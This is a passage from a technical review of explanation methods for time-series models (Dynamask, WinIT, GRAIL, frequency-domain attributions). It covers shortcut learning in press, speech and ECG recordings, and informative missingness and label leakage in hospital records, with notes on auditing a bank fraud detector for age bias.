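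*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (2021) describes another method, Dynamask, which learns a table of numbers in which each entry is the importance of one feature at one time. An entry of 1 keeps the real value, and an entry of 0 replaces it with a smoothed version. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) applies Dynamask to hospital data, using a moving average of the feature's earlier values as the smoothed version and a penalty that pushes most entries towards zero. The entries that remain above zero mark the values needed to preserve the model's prediction.

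Leung and colleagues compared the three methods on spikes with an immediate effect, spikes with a delayed effect, and data with hidden states:

| Method | Immediate spike | Delayed spike | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.803 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Dynamask | 0.503 | 0.502 | 0.278 |
| WinIT | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.260 |

The WinIT paper introduced the delayed spikes to test the ability WinIT was built to have, so its near-perfect score on them is unsurprising. Dynamask's score of 0.502 understates its performance, because it nearly always ranked the right cell first. No method did well on the hidden states, but Dynamask did slightly better than WinIT.

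In the example with three models, these methods made the opposite error to TimeSHAP's. They correctly gave x₁ no importance in models A and C, but FIT and WinIT also gave it 0.00 in model B, which does use it. Dynamask gave it 0.01 in model B, which the paper counts as a correct detection, although it counts another method's 0.01 in model A as a false detection. The paper still considers these three methods the most promising starting point. Oublal and colleagues are more critical of Dynamask and say that similar methods often struggle with dependencies between features and with inputs unlike the training data. This is a difficulty with bank events, for example, because the moving average of a login and a payment is not an event.

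All three methods have a more basic weakness with traits that never change. If a client is 71 at every event, a good generator predicts from the earlier events that the client is 71 now, so WinIT replaces 71 with 71. FIT finds that the current age explains none of the change in the prediction, because the earlier events already gave the model the client's age. Dynamask's moving average of 71, 71 and 71 is also 71, so the penalty pushes the entry for age to zero. From the second event on, all three would give age almost no credit, even if the detector added a large amount to every older client's score. They are suited to finding which new reading changed a patient's prognosis, but not to testing whether a bank's detector relies on age.

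### Grouped players and generated regions

Two methods from 2026 change what counts as a player in the Shapley calculation. *GroupSegment-SHAP* first groups statistically dependent features, then divides each group's history wherever its behaviour shifts. Each player is one group of features during one stretch of time. For example, two blood-pressure readings that fall together over an hour could form a single player, so the method does not split their joint effect across many cells.

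The method had the highest deletion score on all four datasets in the paper. On heart recordings it scored 0.171, compared with 0.132 for the next-best method and 0.098 for TimeSHAP. On synthetic data, its overlap with the true pattern was 0.403, compared with 0.324 and 0.081. The researchers acknowledge that the synthetic test may favour their method, since they built the patterns out of groups and segments. The comparison also put TimeSHAP at a disadvantage by spreading each event's attribution evenly over all its features.

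If GroupSegment-SHAP puts age in the same group as the time since the account was opened, it gives the group a single attribution, so an auditor checking for bias cannot tell which of the two the model uses. But a group that contains a protected attribute and its proxies would show their joint influence, which can look small when split across separate attributions. The method still replaces missing values with averages, so it can produce unrealistic histories.

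GRAIL divides a series into regions that an expert would recognise, such as the waves of a heartbeat, and describes each by features such as its level, trend and peak. When a region is absent from a coalition, a generator produces a plausible replacement to fit the gap. The method then calculates Owen values, a version of Shapley values for players that belong to groups.

*GRAIL* also shows how strongly a test can depend on what replaces a removed region. The researchers replaced each region in two ways, by generating a plausible substitute and by splicing in an artificial one. They then checked whether the regions with the highest attributions had the largest effects. A score of 1 means the rankings by attribution and by effect agree perfectly, and a negative score means they tend to be reversed.

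| Method | Synthetic data, generated | Synthetic data, spliced | Heartbeats, generated | Heartbeats, spliced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| TimeSHAP | −0.303 | 0.550 | 0.591 | 0.440 |
| Dynamask | −0.114 | 0.083 | 0.616 | 0.366 |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | −0.361 | 0.525 | 0.453 | 0.335 |

On synthetic data, either GRAIL or TimeSHAP looks faithful and the other looks worse than useless, depending on how the test removes a region. The researchers use "teaching-to-the-test" to describe how a method does well when the test removes evidence the same way the method does. This applies to GRAIL's best scores too. The heartbeat results are more reassuring because all four methods score above zero whichever way regions are removed, though TimeSHAP scores higher than GRAIL with spliced replacements. The researchers tested their own reimplementation of GroupSegment-SHAP,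 which may differ from the original.

Generated replacements are realistic only if the generator fits the data well. GRAIL's generator fitted the synthetic series less well than real heartbeats, yet GRAIL had one of its highest faithfulness scores there. A good faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that the replacements are realistic. The generator's uncertainty estimates were also unreliable on both datasets. The full method took 17.9 seconds per heartbeat, or about five hours for 1,000. A bank would need a different generator that could produce believable sequences of logins and payments.

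GRAIL's treatment of fixed traits is more directly useful for a bias check. It treats age and sex as one player each, alongside the regions of the signal. The researchers tested this on 40 cases with a model that detects thickened heart muscle from a heartbeat. Age had an average absolute attribution of 1.66, compared with 1.43 for the main spike of the heartbeat, where cardiologists chiefly look for this condition, and 0.24 for sex. Age was the most important player in 62.5% of cases. As a separate check, the researchers changed only the age to a typical value, which shifted the model's output by an average of 1.15 in the same units. The explanation reveals the model's reliance on age, though that reliance may be legitimate, because doctors also take age into account when they read these signals.

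### What a false reading does to an audit

Suppose older clients often ask a relative to update their contact details, and a detector treats this change as suspicious for months afterwards. An investigator who reviews a blocked payment with a gradient map might see only the last few events credited, such as a large amount and a new device. Each false alarm would then have a plausible explanation, and the investigator would have no reason to suspect a pattern among older clients.

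The harm is greater if the bank uses explanations to decide which groups to audit. If the takeover study had used a method that compares age with its own moving average, age would have had an attribution close to zero. The researchers might then have had no reason to compare false positive rates by age, and the disparity could have remained.

An explanation can wrongly suggest age bias when it overstates the importance of age, perhaps because the method marked every feature of an important event as important or because it created a client who could not exist. The bank might then remove age from the model and announce that it had fixed the problem. If the extra false alarms came from the settings changes, older clients would still get them, but the bank would have stopped looking for the cause. If there was no disparity, the bank would have paid for unnecessary retraining and wrongly accused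 its own staff of building a discriminatory model.

An explanation that wrongly attributes scores to age is easier to catch than one that misses a bias, because the bank can change age throughout a sample of histories and see that the scores stay the same. When an explanation misses a bias, no attribution looks suspicious, so the bank has to test the explanation method in advance. It could make a copy of the detector that adds 0.10 to the score of every client over 65, then explain both versions. If the average client is younger than 65, exact Shapley values for whole features would raise age's attribution by 0.10 for each of the older clients. A method that shows no difference between the two versions cannot establish that the original detector doesn't rely on age.

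## Shortcuts in sensor and speech recordings

A recording carries traces of the machine, microphone or room that produced it, and a model can learn these traces instead of the defect or illness it should detect. These shortcuts are easier to study in sensor and speech recordings than in bank histories because engineers often know what each part of a signal means, and researchers can add a false clue or remove one and measure how the model's accuracy changes.

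### A metal press at different speeds

*Right on Time* (Kraus, Steinmann and colleagues, 2024) studies a high-speed press that shapes parts from a strip of sheet metal. A force sensor above the punch recorded one curve per stroke, which the researchers rescaled to 4,096 points. They deliberately produced defective parts by changing the stiffness of the springs that hold the metal down, which made the parts tear. The dataset, P2S, contains 2,264 strokes at six speeds, and the task is to tell from the curve whether the part is defective.

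The speed of the press does not affect the quality of the part, but it changes the friction and the impact of the plate that holds the metal. An expert marked four stretches of the curve that vary with speed: when the plate lands, when the punch starts shaping the metal, when the punch withdraws and when the plate lifts. Together they make up about 27% of the curve. The researchers then split the data so that speed gave away the answer in training and misled the model in testing:

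| | Training (strokes per minute) | Test (strokes per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal parts | 80, 100, 150 | 175, 200, 225 |
| Defective parts | 175, 200, 225 | 80, 100, 150 |

A convolutional network, which slides small learned filters along the curve, had a test accuracy of 0.66. When normal and defective parts came from the same speeds, its accuracy was 0.95, even though the test speeds differed from the training speeds. Varying speed was therefore not a problem by itself.

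A network that relied only on speed would have been wrong about every stroke in the first test. The actual network's accuracy of 0.66 suggests that it combined speed with real signs of a defect. The standard deviation over five training runs was 0.14, so some of the trained networks probably relied on speed much more than others.

The researchers explained the network with integrated gradients, and the attributions concentrated on the two middle stretches, where the punch enters and leaves the metal. The expert could rule out these stretches as signs of a defect, but someone without that knowledge might have found the explanation convincing because the press does its main work then. The researchers already knew about the effect of speed and arranged the split themselves, so the experiment does not show that attributions would reveal a shortcut nobody suspected.

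### Penalising attributions in marked regions

Right on Time is also the name of their repair. A person marks the parts of the input that should not matter, and training then penalises the model for attributions there. The total loss, which training tries to minimise, is

L = L(answer) + λ₁ L(time) + λ₂ L(frequency)

The first term measures wrong answers, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the penalties. The penalty in time is

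L(time) = (1/D) Σ [ a(x,t) × e(x,t) ]²

Here D is the number of recordings, e(x,t) is the attribution of time point t in recording x, and a(x,t) is 1 if someone has marked that point and 0 otherwise. The sum covers all recordings and time points. Suppose a recording has attributions of 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, and an expert marks the second point. Only the marked point adds to the penalty, which is 0.36 for this recording and falls to 0.01 if training reduces that point's attribution to 0.1.

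Every stroke of the press goes through the same cycle, so one set of marks can work for all of them. The researchers first marked the two middle stretches. The new attributions still included stretches that vary with speed, so the researchers marked the other two as well.

| Stretches marked | Test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| Two | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| Four | 0.82 | 0.06 |
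| None, but speed does not reveal the answer | 0.95 | 0.01 |

The gain from marking the last two stretches is uncertain because it is smaller than the variation between runs. The repaired network also remained well below 0.95. It may still have used speed in some other way, or the marks may have covered useful information. The unmarked parts do include the stretches where the springs compress and relax, a sensible place to look for a defect caused by the springs.

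A bank that penalised attributions to a client's age could face the same problem the researchers had after their first attempt, because the model could switch to a proxy for age.

The press model is convolutional, so the experiment does not show how well the repair works on a recurrent model. The shortcut came from the data, so a recurrent model trained on the same strokes could learn it too. The penalty can be applied to any model with gradients, and Kraus and colleagues also used it successfully on transformers. However, the penalty acts on attributions, and it reduces the model's reliance on the shortcut only if those attributions are faithful. If an early event has a strong influence but a small gradient, as can happen in a recurrent model, the penalty will be close to zero and training will do little to remove the shortcut. Testing on data without the shortcut, as the researchers did,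 is therefore essential to the repair.

### Why a hum cannot be marked in time

Some shortcuts run through the whole recording. If a constant electrical hum accompanies one class, every time point contains some of it. Marking the hum in time would mean marking the entire recording, and the penalty would push the model to ignore everything. The Fourier transform solves this by rewriting a recording as a sum of waves of different frequencies. A tiny recording with four time points shows the difference:

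| | Values over time | Mean | Slow wave | Fast wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without hum | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3 | 1.41 | 0 |
| With hum | 3, 1, 5, 3 | 3 | 1.41 | 1 |

The hum adds 1, −1, 1, −1. It changes all four values over time but only one of the three entries for frequency.

Suppose a model adds the first and third values, subtracts the second and fourth, and divides the result by four. It scores 0 without the hum and 1 with it, so it detects only the hum. With a baseline of zero, its attributions over time are 0.75, −0.25, 1.25 and −0.75. The third point looks most important only because the recording is highest there.

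Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, showed how to convert attributions over time into attributions over frequency without retraining the model. The method divides the credit at each time point among the waves in proportion to what each contributes to the value there, then adds up the credit for each wave. In the example, the fast wave gets 1 and the slow wave and the mean get 0, so the explanation now identifies the hum.

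They tested the method on recordings of spoken digits, adding noise to every "zero" in the training data. The resulting model classified 98% of noisy recordings as "zero", whatever the speaker had said. The explanation over time differed visibly from an ordinary model's only by giving some credit to the beginning and end, where nobody was speaking. The explanation over frequency concentrated the credit between 0 and 50 cycles per second, where the noise was.

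Kraus and colleagues use a simpler conversion for their frequency penalty. They apply the Fourier transform to the attributions as if these were a signal. Each frequency then has two numbers, a real part and an imaginary part, which together describe the size and timing of the wave:

L(frequency) = (1/D) Σ [ (a_re × Re ê)² + (a_im × Im ê)² ]

Here ê is the transformed attribution, and a_re and a_im are the marks for its real and imaginary parts. In the four-point example, this conversion gives sizes of 3 for the fast wave, 1 for the mean and 0.71 for the slow wave. Marking the fast wave would therefore penalise most of the model's reliance on the hum, though the separation is less clean than with the method of Vielhaben and colleagues.

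Kraus and colleagues planted two shortcuts in a set of sleep recordings to test both penalties together. One was a wave in a fixed stretch of time, and the other was a faint wave throughout the recording. Neither appeared in the test data.

| Shortcuts marked | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 |
| Only the one in time | 0.24 |
| Only the one in frequency | 0.04 |
| Both | 0.48 |
| None planted | 0.62 |

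Marking only one shortcut helped little because the model could still rely on the other. Marking every recording was less important. With only the shortcut in time, marking 5% of the recordings raised accuracy from 0.10 to 0.53, and marking all of them raised it to 0.54.

These tests with planted shortcuts were favourable to the method in one respect, because the researchers chose the penalty strength using validation data without the shortcuts. A company that has only just discovered a shortcut may have no such data.

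### A single planted spike

Ibarra, Cantu and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-based Model Shortcut Detection for Time Series Classification*, tried a much smaller shortcut. They added a spike to the first time point of every training series in one class and left the other class and the test data unchanged. On GunPoint, a dataset of human movements with 150 time points per series, the accuracy of a convolutional network fell from 90% to 49% because it relied on the spike instead of the movement.

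The researchers also proposed a score for detecting such a shortcut from the training data alone. For each time point, it averages the gradient of the model's error over all the training series in a class and ignores the sign of the result. The score is the largest of these averages divided by their sum:

score = max δ(t) / Σ δ(t)

If all 150 points in GunPoint mattered equally, the score would be about 0.007. Adding the spike increased the altered class's score from 0.036 to 0.218. With a threshold of 0.15, the method identified the altered class in 19 of 24 datasets and raised no false alarms on the original versions.

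The absence of false alarms is less impressive than it sounds. The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.15 and reports no separate data for setting it. The highest score on any original dataset was 0.146, just below the threshold. If the researchers chose the threshold after seeing the scores, they could have guaranteed this result. Applying other thresholds to the published scores gives a better idea of the trade-off:

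| Threshold | Altered classes caught (of 24) | Original datasets wrongly flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 22 | 2 |
| 0.15 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 13 | 0 |

The 24 datasets were also chosen from 40 because the spike clearly harmed the model on them. This is reasonable for measuring how many harmful shortcuts the score catches, but the other 16 datasets could have produced more false alarms.

The score also depends on series length, so a single threshold does not work equally well for short and long series. The original dataset that scored 0.146 had 24 time points, so a perfectly even spread would have scored 0.042, compared with 0.001 for a series of 900 points. A bank whose histories range from ten events to a thousand would need to adjust for length.

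The score works because the spike is always in the same place. It would probably miss a hum, which affects all time points, or a suspicious event that occurs early in one client's history and late in another's.

### Silence in clinical speech

Researchers often call a model that relies on a shortcut a Clever Hans. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains, Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reacting to the questioners' facial expressions. Similarly, some models that detect illness from speech appear to rely on the background of the recording.

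Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, examined the Pitt corpus, the largest public set of recordings for this task. People with and without Alzheimer's disease describe the same picture to an interviewer. The researchers trained a transformer on different parts of the recordings and compared the results with Mandarin recordings of the same task:

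| Part of the recording | Pitt | Pitt after noise removal | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.2% | 82.0% | 81.0% |
| Participant's speech | 90.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
| Silence | 98.9% | 63.1% | 57.3% |

The model was most accurate on the silent parts of the recordings. It could not simply use the length of the pauses, because the researchers joined each recording's silent stretches together and used only the first 35 seconds. After they removed noise, its accuracy on silence fell to 63.1%. A model could do as well by diagnosing every participant with Alzheimer's disease, because about 63% of them had it.

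In another test, the researchers trained the model on participants' speech and then gave it only the interviewer's speech. It still identified the participant's diagnosis in 83.1% of cases, compared with 64.1% for the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers may speak differently to people with dementia, which could explain part of this result but not why silence worked even better. The likely cause is a difference in background noise between the two groups' recordings.

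*All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) looked for the same problem in five other collections, using either the first second of a recording, the full recording or only the parts without speech. The first second is revealing because it often contains no speech from the participant. In the recordings of dysarthria, a speech disorder caused by poor muscle control, 85% of the files had no speech in that second.

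The table gives the results with features from wav2vec 2.0, a pretrained speech model. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect. The stuttering collection has no healthy speakers, so its task was to identify the recording location.

| Recordings | Speakers | First second | Full recording | Without speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dysarthria (TORGO) | 15 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Depression (DAIC-WoZ) | 275 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
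| Parkinson's disease (Neurovoz) | 112 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Parkinson's disease (MDVR-KCL) | 37 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Stuttering, recording site (UCLASS) | 128 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.89 |

The stuttering result shows that a recording site leaves a recognisable trace even without speech. A model could use this trace as a shortcut whenever patients and healthy people are recorded in different places. Besides background noise, it could use the microphone, the recording volume or the experimenter's voice.

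The evidence is weaker for the other illness datasets than for the Pitt corpus. The dysarthria collection has only 15 speakers, so about three were in the test set. Dysarthria can also affect breathing, which may be audible between words and would be a legitimate clue. In the depression collection, about 76% of participants were not depressed, so a model that called everyone healthy would have an F1 score of about 0.66. A score of 0.74, with or without speech, is only slightly better. For MDVR-KCL, removing the speech made this model much worse, as expected if it relied on speech.

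Jouaiti and Ma also calculated Shapley values for the dysarthria recordings, using 88 acoustic features. The most important features concerned loudness, which can depend on how close a person sits to the microphone. Loudness was a plausible shortcut, but adjusting all the recordings to the same overall loudness did not solve the problem. The F1 score on silence was 0.92 after the adjustment, compared with 0.90 before, and other features became the most important on full recordings.

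In both studies, the main evidence came from restricting the input, and explanations had at most a supporting role. Jouaiti and Ma used a set of decision trees on summary features, so their results are more informative about the recordings than about how sequence models behave. The same test is easy to apply to a sequence model. If a model can still make the diagnosis from recordings with the speech removed, its accuracy on full recordings is not good evidence that it recognises the illness.

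Such a shortcut can also become a bias. Suppose a hospital records dementia patients on a noisy ward and healthy volunteers in a quiet office. A model that learns to associate background noise with dementia could give more false diagnoses to healthy people who live in noisy homes.

### Silence in fake speech

Silence is also a shortcut in ASVspoof 2019, a widely used dataset for testing detectors of computer-generated speech. Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021), who tested a recurrent model, noticed in *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* that the genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end. Speech generators usually produce little silence because their developers trim it from the training data.

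A simple network that received only the length of the opening silence had an equal error rate of 15.1%. This is the error rate at the threshold where the detector's false positive and false negative rates are equal, and random guessing gives 50%. An LSTM with access to the sound had an error rate of 7.35%, which rose to 35.32% when the researchers trimmed the silence from the test recordings.

Part of this increase could have come from the unfamiliar abrupt beginnings and endings. But an LSTM that was also trained on trimmed recordings still had an error rate of 27.28%, so most of the original model's advantage seems to have come from the silence.

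The problem persists with newer models. In *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, Elabid and Arar (2026) trained small classifiers on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a pretrained speech model. Trimming silence from only the test recordings raised the error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. The organisers of the next ASVspoof competition included a hidden test partly to measure this reliance on silence. According to *ASVspoof 2021* (2022), the best systems for detecting generated speech had error rates below 10% in the main test and above 20% in the hidden one.

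Müller and colleagues accept the character of the silence as a legitimate clue, because a generator may be unable to imitate the faint background noise of a real room. These generators also produce less silence, but its length is a poor clue for a security system because a forger could add a second of silence to the recording.

An opening silence, unlike a hum, occurs at a definite time, so an ordinary explanation can highlight it. The earlier ASVspoof 2017 dataset, in which the fakes were replayed recordings of real speech, had a similar problem. In *Voice biometric system security design and analysis of countermeasures for replay attacks*, Chettri applied an explanation method to a convolutional detector and found that it relied heavily on the first few milliseconds. The likely reason, described in *A Study On Convolutional Neural Network Based End-To-End Replay Anti-Spoofing* (2018), is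 that genuine recordings began with a run of zeros that the replayed ones lacked.

### Artefacts in electrocardiograms

Vielhaben and colleagues applied their frequency explanations to a convolutional network that sorts heartbeats into five types. For 44.3% of the beats, the most important component was the mean of the signal. Cardiologists look at the shape and timing of the waves instead, so the researchers concluded that the network had learned a shortcut.

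This conclusion is less certain than the one about noisy digits, where the shortcut was planted and its effect confirmed. The recordings had been padded to a fixed length, so the mean may partly reflect how long a beat lasted, which can be medically relevant. Shifting every beat up or down by a constant and counting the changed predictions would show directly how much the network depends on the mean.

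Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026), in *Mixed Signals*, planted three artefacts in electrocardiograms: mains hum, a calibration pulse at the start, and a filter that removed detail above about 20 cycles per second. Each artefact appeared in 98% of the training recordings from people with a heart attack and in 2% of the others. In networks trained on these recordings, the artefact alone could reverse 75% to 91% of the heart-attack predictions.

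In an explanation, the calibration pulse would appear at a particular time and the hum at a particular frequency. The filter is harder to show because it removes part of the signal. The method of Vielhaben and colleagues credits each wave in proportion to its contribution to the recording, so a missing wave gets none, even if the network relies on its absence.

Varam and colleagues used language models instead of attributions to find the artefacts. They gave the language models access to the network, its weights and recordings from a second hospital where the network performed badly. The language models could run the network up to 30 times, including on signals they designed. Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM-5.3 identified all three artefacts, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash missed the filter. None of them falsely reported an artefact in a control case where the second hospital differed only in having more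 severely ill patients.

They also edited the networks' weights to remove the shortcuts. After the edits by Claude Opus 5.5, the artefacts could reverse at most 2% of the heart-attack predictions. The networks' AUROC for detecting heart attacks in new recordings rose from 0.67–0.69 to 0.84–0.86. Retraining methods designed for a known artefact did slightly better, but someone has to identify the artefact first.

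Each language model attempted each case only once, so it is unclear how reliably the models would repeat this success. The instructions also told them that the network performed worse at the second hospital, especially on heart attacks, and that relying on anything that did not come from the heart was a defect. A bank could not give such a clear rule for its takeover detector, because a client's age may be related to a real difference in risk.

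## Faults carried by timing, gaps and later information

Hospital records, like sensor recordings, carry traces of how people made them, but many of these traces lie outside the recorded values. For example, a blood test has a result and an hour when a doctor ordered it, while patients whose doctors never ordered the test have a gap in their records. A model can learn from the hour and the gap as well as from the result.

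Missingness is informative when the absence of a value helps predict the outcome. This is common in hospitals because doctors order tests when they are worried. Leakage occurs when a model has an input that exists only because someone already knows or suspects the outcome, such as a prescription for the disease the model should predict. In bank records, three weeks without a login can be informative missingness, and a replacement card is leakage if the bank issued it after the client reported a theft.

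A model can reasonably use a gap in testing, since the gap can reflect how worried a doctor was, and that worry is real evidence about the patient. Using the gap becomes a fault if the model is supposed to find patients whom doctors have overlooked, if testing habits change, or if doctors test one group less than another that is equally ill.

### The hour of a test and its result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured how well the timing of a laboratory test predicts survival. They used the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals to predict who would be alive three years later, using one of 272 common tests at a time. For 233 of the tests, whether a test had been ordered was associated with survival. An order usually went with lower survival, but for 22 tests, including cholesterol tests from routine check-ups, it went with higher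 survival.

They then compared the test's result with its timing, meaning the hour, the weekday and the time since the previous test of the same kind. One or both improved the prediction for 174 tests, and timing did better than the result for 118 of these. White blood cell counts show how large the effect can be:

| Normal count | Three-year survival | Abnormal count | Three-year survival |
|---|---|---|---|
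| At 4 am | 85.4% | At 4 pm | 93.0% (low), 91.4% (high) |
| On a Sunday | 87.8% | On a Wednesday | 87.4% (low), 88.8% (high) |
| Less than a day after the last count | 78.9% | At least a year after the last count | 97.4% (low), 95.3% (high) |

A normal count at 4 am is a worse sign than an abnormal one at 4 pm because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night. Much of the advantage of timing came from the interval between tests. When the researchers used only one test per patient, which removed the interval, the result was the best single predictor for 106 of 248 tests and the hour was the best for 104. A sequence model's input includes every interval, so it has more opportunity to learn from timing than a model of single results.

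The prediction models were deliberately simple. Some blood values vary naturally over the day, so part of the effect of the hour may be biological. The researchers showed the role of timing by comparing models with different inputs, without using an explanation method. They also warned that a model built this way might be useful only at the two hospitals, but they did not test this at other hospitals.

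The patients most at risk are those who are very ill but get few tests. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia and found that severely ill patients had about five times as many days with laboratory results as healthy ones. A model trained on such records could learn to treat few tests as a sign of good health. Suppose it raises an alarm only for patients who have had a certain test, and doctors order that test for 80% of the dying patients in one group but 50% in another. The model then misses at least 20% of the deaths in the first group and at least 50% in the second. Comparing only false positive rates would not reveal this difference.

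### A gap filled with the average

Developers often replace missing values with the average of the recorded ones, which seems to remove the information in the gap. An invented example shows why it may not. Lactate is a substance in the blood that can rise in severe infection. Suppose doctors measure it in 200 of 1,000 patients, and the average result is 2.4:

| Patients | Number | Lactate after filling | Deaths | Risk |
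|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested, low result | 100 | 1.0 | 20 | 20% |
| Tested, high result | 100 | 3.8 | 20 | 20% |
| Not tested | 800 | 2.4 | 16 | 2% |

The lactate level itself does not help predict death here, since patients with low and high results die equally often. But a model can learn that a value of exactly 2.4, the filled-in average, means a 2% risk and any other value means 20%. It can then infer whether a doctor was worried enough to order the test from a column that appears to contain only blood values. Gaps are even easier to recognise in a sequence, because real readings vary from hour to hour and a filled-in average does not.

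An attribution can make this harder to see. TimeSHAP would replace lactate with its average, 2.4. This changes nothing for an untested patient, so lactate would get an attribution of zero even though the model's score depends entirely on the gap. For a patient with a low result of 1.0, the replacement lowers the score from 0.20 to 0.02, so lactate gets an attribution of 0.18, and an analyst would conclude that low lactate is dangerous. With a baseline of 1.0 instead, an untested patient's lactate would get −0.18, as if the patient had received a reassuring test result.

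A separate marker for "not measured" makes it easier to find out whether a model relies on whether a test was done. If the marker gets a large attribution, the model is using someone's decision to test, and an auditor can ask whether it should. A small attribution doesn't rule out this reliance, because the column with filled-in values still contains the same information.

In *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data*, Shahin, Chaisutyakorn and colleagues (2026) proved a general version of this. Filling in missing values conceals whether a test took place only if the filled-in values have the same distribution as the measured ones, so a single average or a special code such as −1 does not conceal it. They also proved that when the decision to test depends on the patient's condition, the records are not enough to determine how much of the predictive information comes from the blood value and how much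 from the decision. In one small example, two sets of assumptions about the untested patients fitted the records equally well, but the value and the decision together carried 0.247 bits of information about the outcome under one and 0.556 under the other. An attribution can describe how a model uses the two columns, but it cannot determine how the information is divided between them in the patients.

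More elaborate methods of filling gaps do not necessarily remove the pattern of which values were measured. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* describes a transformer that fills gaps in 39 blood measurements before a second model makes a prediction. The paper acknowledges that the pattern remains partly accessible to the second model. Gaps can also outnumber recorded values. In *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026), three specialised tests were missing for more than 99% of 707 patients.

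In *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) found a related fault in data used to predict deaths from pneumonia. Heart rate was missing for 91% of patients, apparently because staff did not record normal rates, and the data had zeros in place of the missing values. No patient had a recorded rate between 38 and 125, so the model filled that range by extending the risk of the abnormal rates on either side. It therefore scored normal heart rates as dangerous. This would cause false alarms at a hospital that recorded normal rates, but would not affect patients whose normal rates also appeared as zeros.

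In this case an explanation exposed the fault, which previous users of the data had not noticed. The model was a sum of separate curves, one per input, and the curve for heart rate was visibly wrong. A recurrent model has no such curve to inspect, but plotting heart rate attributions against heart rate for many patients might reveal the same empty range.

### Recurrent models that use gaps on purpose

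Some developers give a model the gaps openly. GRU-D, which Che, Purushotham and colleagues (2016), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing Values*, introduced, is a GRU with two extra inputs for each feature. One is a mask, which is 1 if someone measured the feature at that step and 0 otherwise. The other is δ, the time since the last measurement. The model replaces a missing value with a mixture of the last value and the average:

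filled value = γ × last value + (1 − γ) × average, where γ = exp(−max(0, wδ + b))

The model learns w and b from the data. If w is 0.1 per hour and b is 0, a heart rate of 120 measured five hours ago has a weight of 0.61. If the average is 80, the filled value is 104, and it moves closer to 80 as time passes. GRU-D shrinks its hidden state in a similar way, so old information fades when no new measurements arrive.

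Che and colleagues tested four ways of handling gaps on two sets of hospital records, predicting from the first 48 hours whether a patient would die in hospital. The larger set, MIMIC-III, had 19,714 admissions. The table gives the AUROC:

| Handling of gaps in a GRU | MIMIC-III | PhysioNet |
|---|---|---|
| Fill with the average | 0.819 | 0.820 |
| Repeat the last value | 0.825 | 0.816 |
| Fill with the average, add mask and δ | 0.838 | 0.816 |
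| GRU-D | 0.853 | 0.842 |

The mask and δ alone helped on one dataset but not the other, while GRU-D did best on both. In a further test on gesture recordings, the researchers artificially removed values and varied how strongly the gaps correlated with the label. Models with filled-in values and no mask performed about the same in every version, so they apparently did not use the gaps. This suggests that not every model behaves like the one in the lactate example. A decision tree can easily isolate the exact value 2.4, which may be harder for a recurrent network.

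If a model uses a mask, an auditor can measure the effect of a test result by changing the measured value to the average while leaving the mask at 1. The auditor can measure the effect of having been tested by changing the value, the mask and δ together, as if the test had never taken place. If the model in the lactate example had used a mask, the first change would have had no effect on a tested patient's score, and the second would have lowered it from 0.20 to 0.02. An attribution method that replaces values but never changes the mask would miss the model's reliance on testing.

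A model that uses gaps in records can fail when the reasons for those gaps change. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections, gives the example of nurses who must start ticking a box for every routine check because it counts towards their performance reviews. An entry then no longer indicates that a nurse was concerned. Testing on records from later years could reveal this problem if the change has happened by then.

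### Codes that someone adds after discharge

Leakage is easiest to recognise when an input is clearly recorded after the outcome. Hospitals assign diagnostic codes to each stay for billing and finalise them only after the patient has left or died. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, trained three kinds of model to predict death in hospital from these codes alone. They used 422,534 admissions, training on the earliest 70% and testing on the latest 20%. The models' AUROCs were between 0.971 and 0.976, higher than published models had achieved on the same data with many more inputs.

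Splitting the admissions by time did not expose the leakage, because the later admissions also included their final codes. Such a split can show whether a model still works after medical practice has changed. Detecting leakage requires removing from each stay any information the hospital did not yet have at the intended time of prediction. This is impossible for the diagnostic codes, because the database does not give times for them.

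The explanations were more informative, because the most influential codes included brain death, cardiac arrest and palliative care, which are clearly not early warnings. But the researchers had set out to demonstrate leakage, and not every leaking code is so obvious. The code for a superficial injury of the cornea had considerable importance in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that doctors document minor conditions when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code may have indicated low risk.

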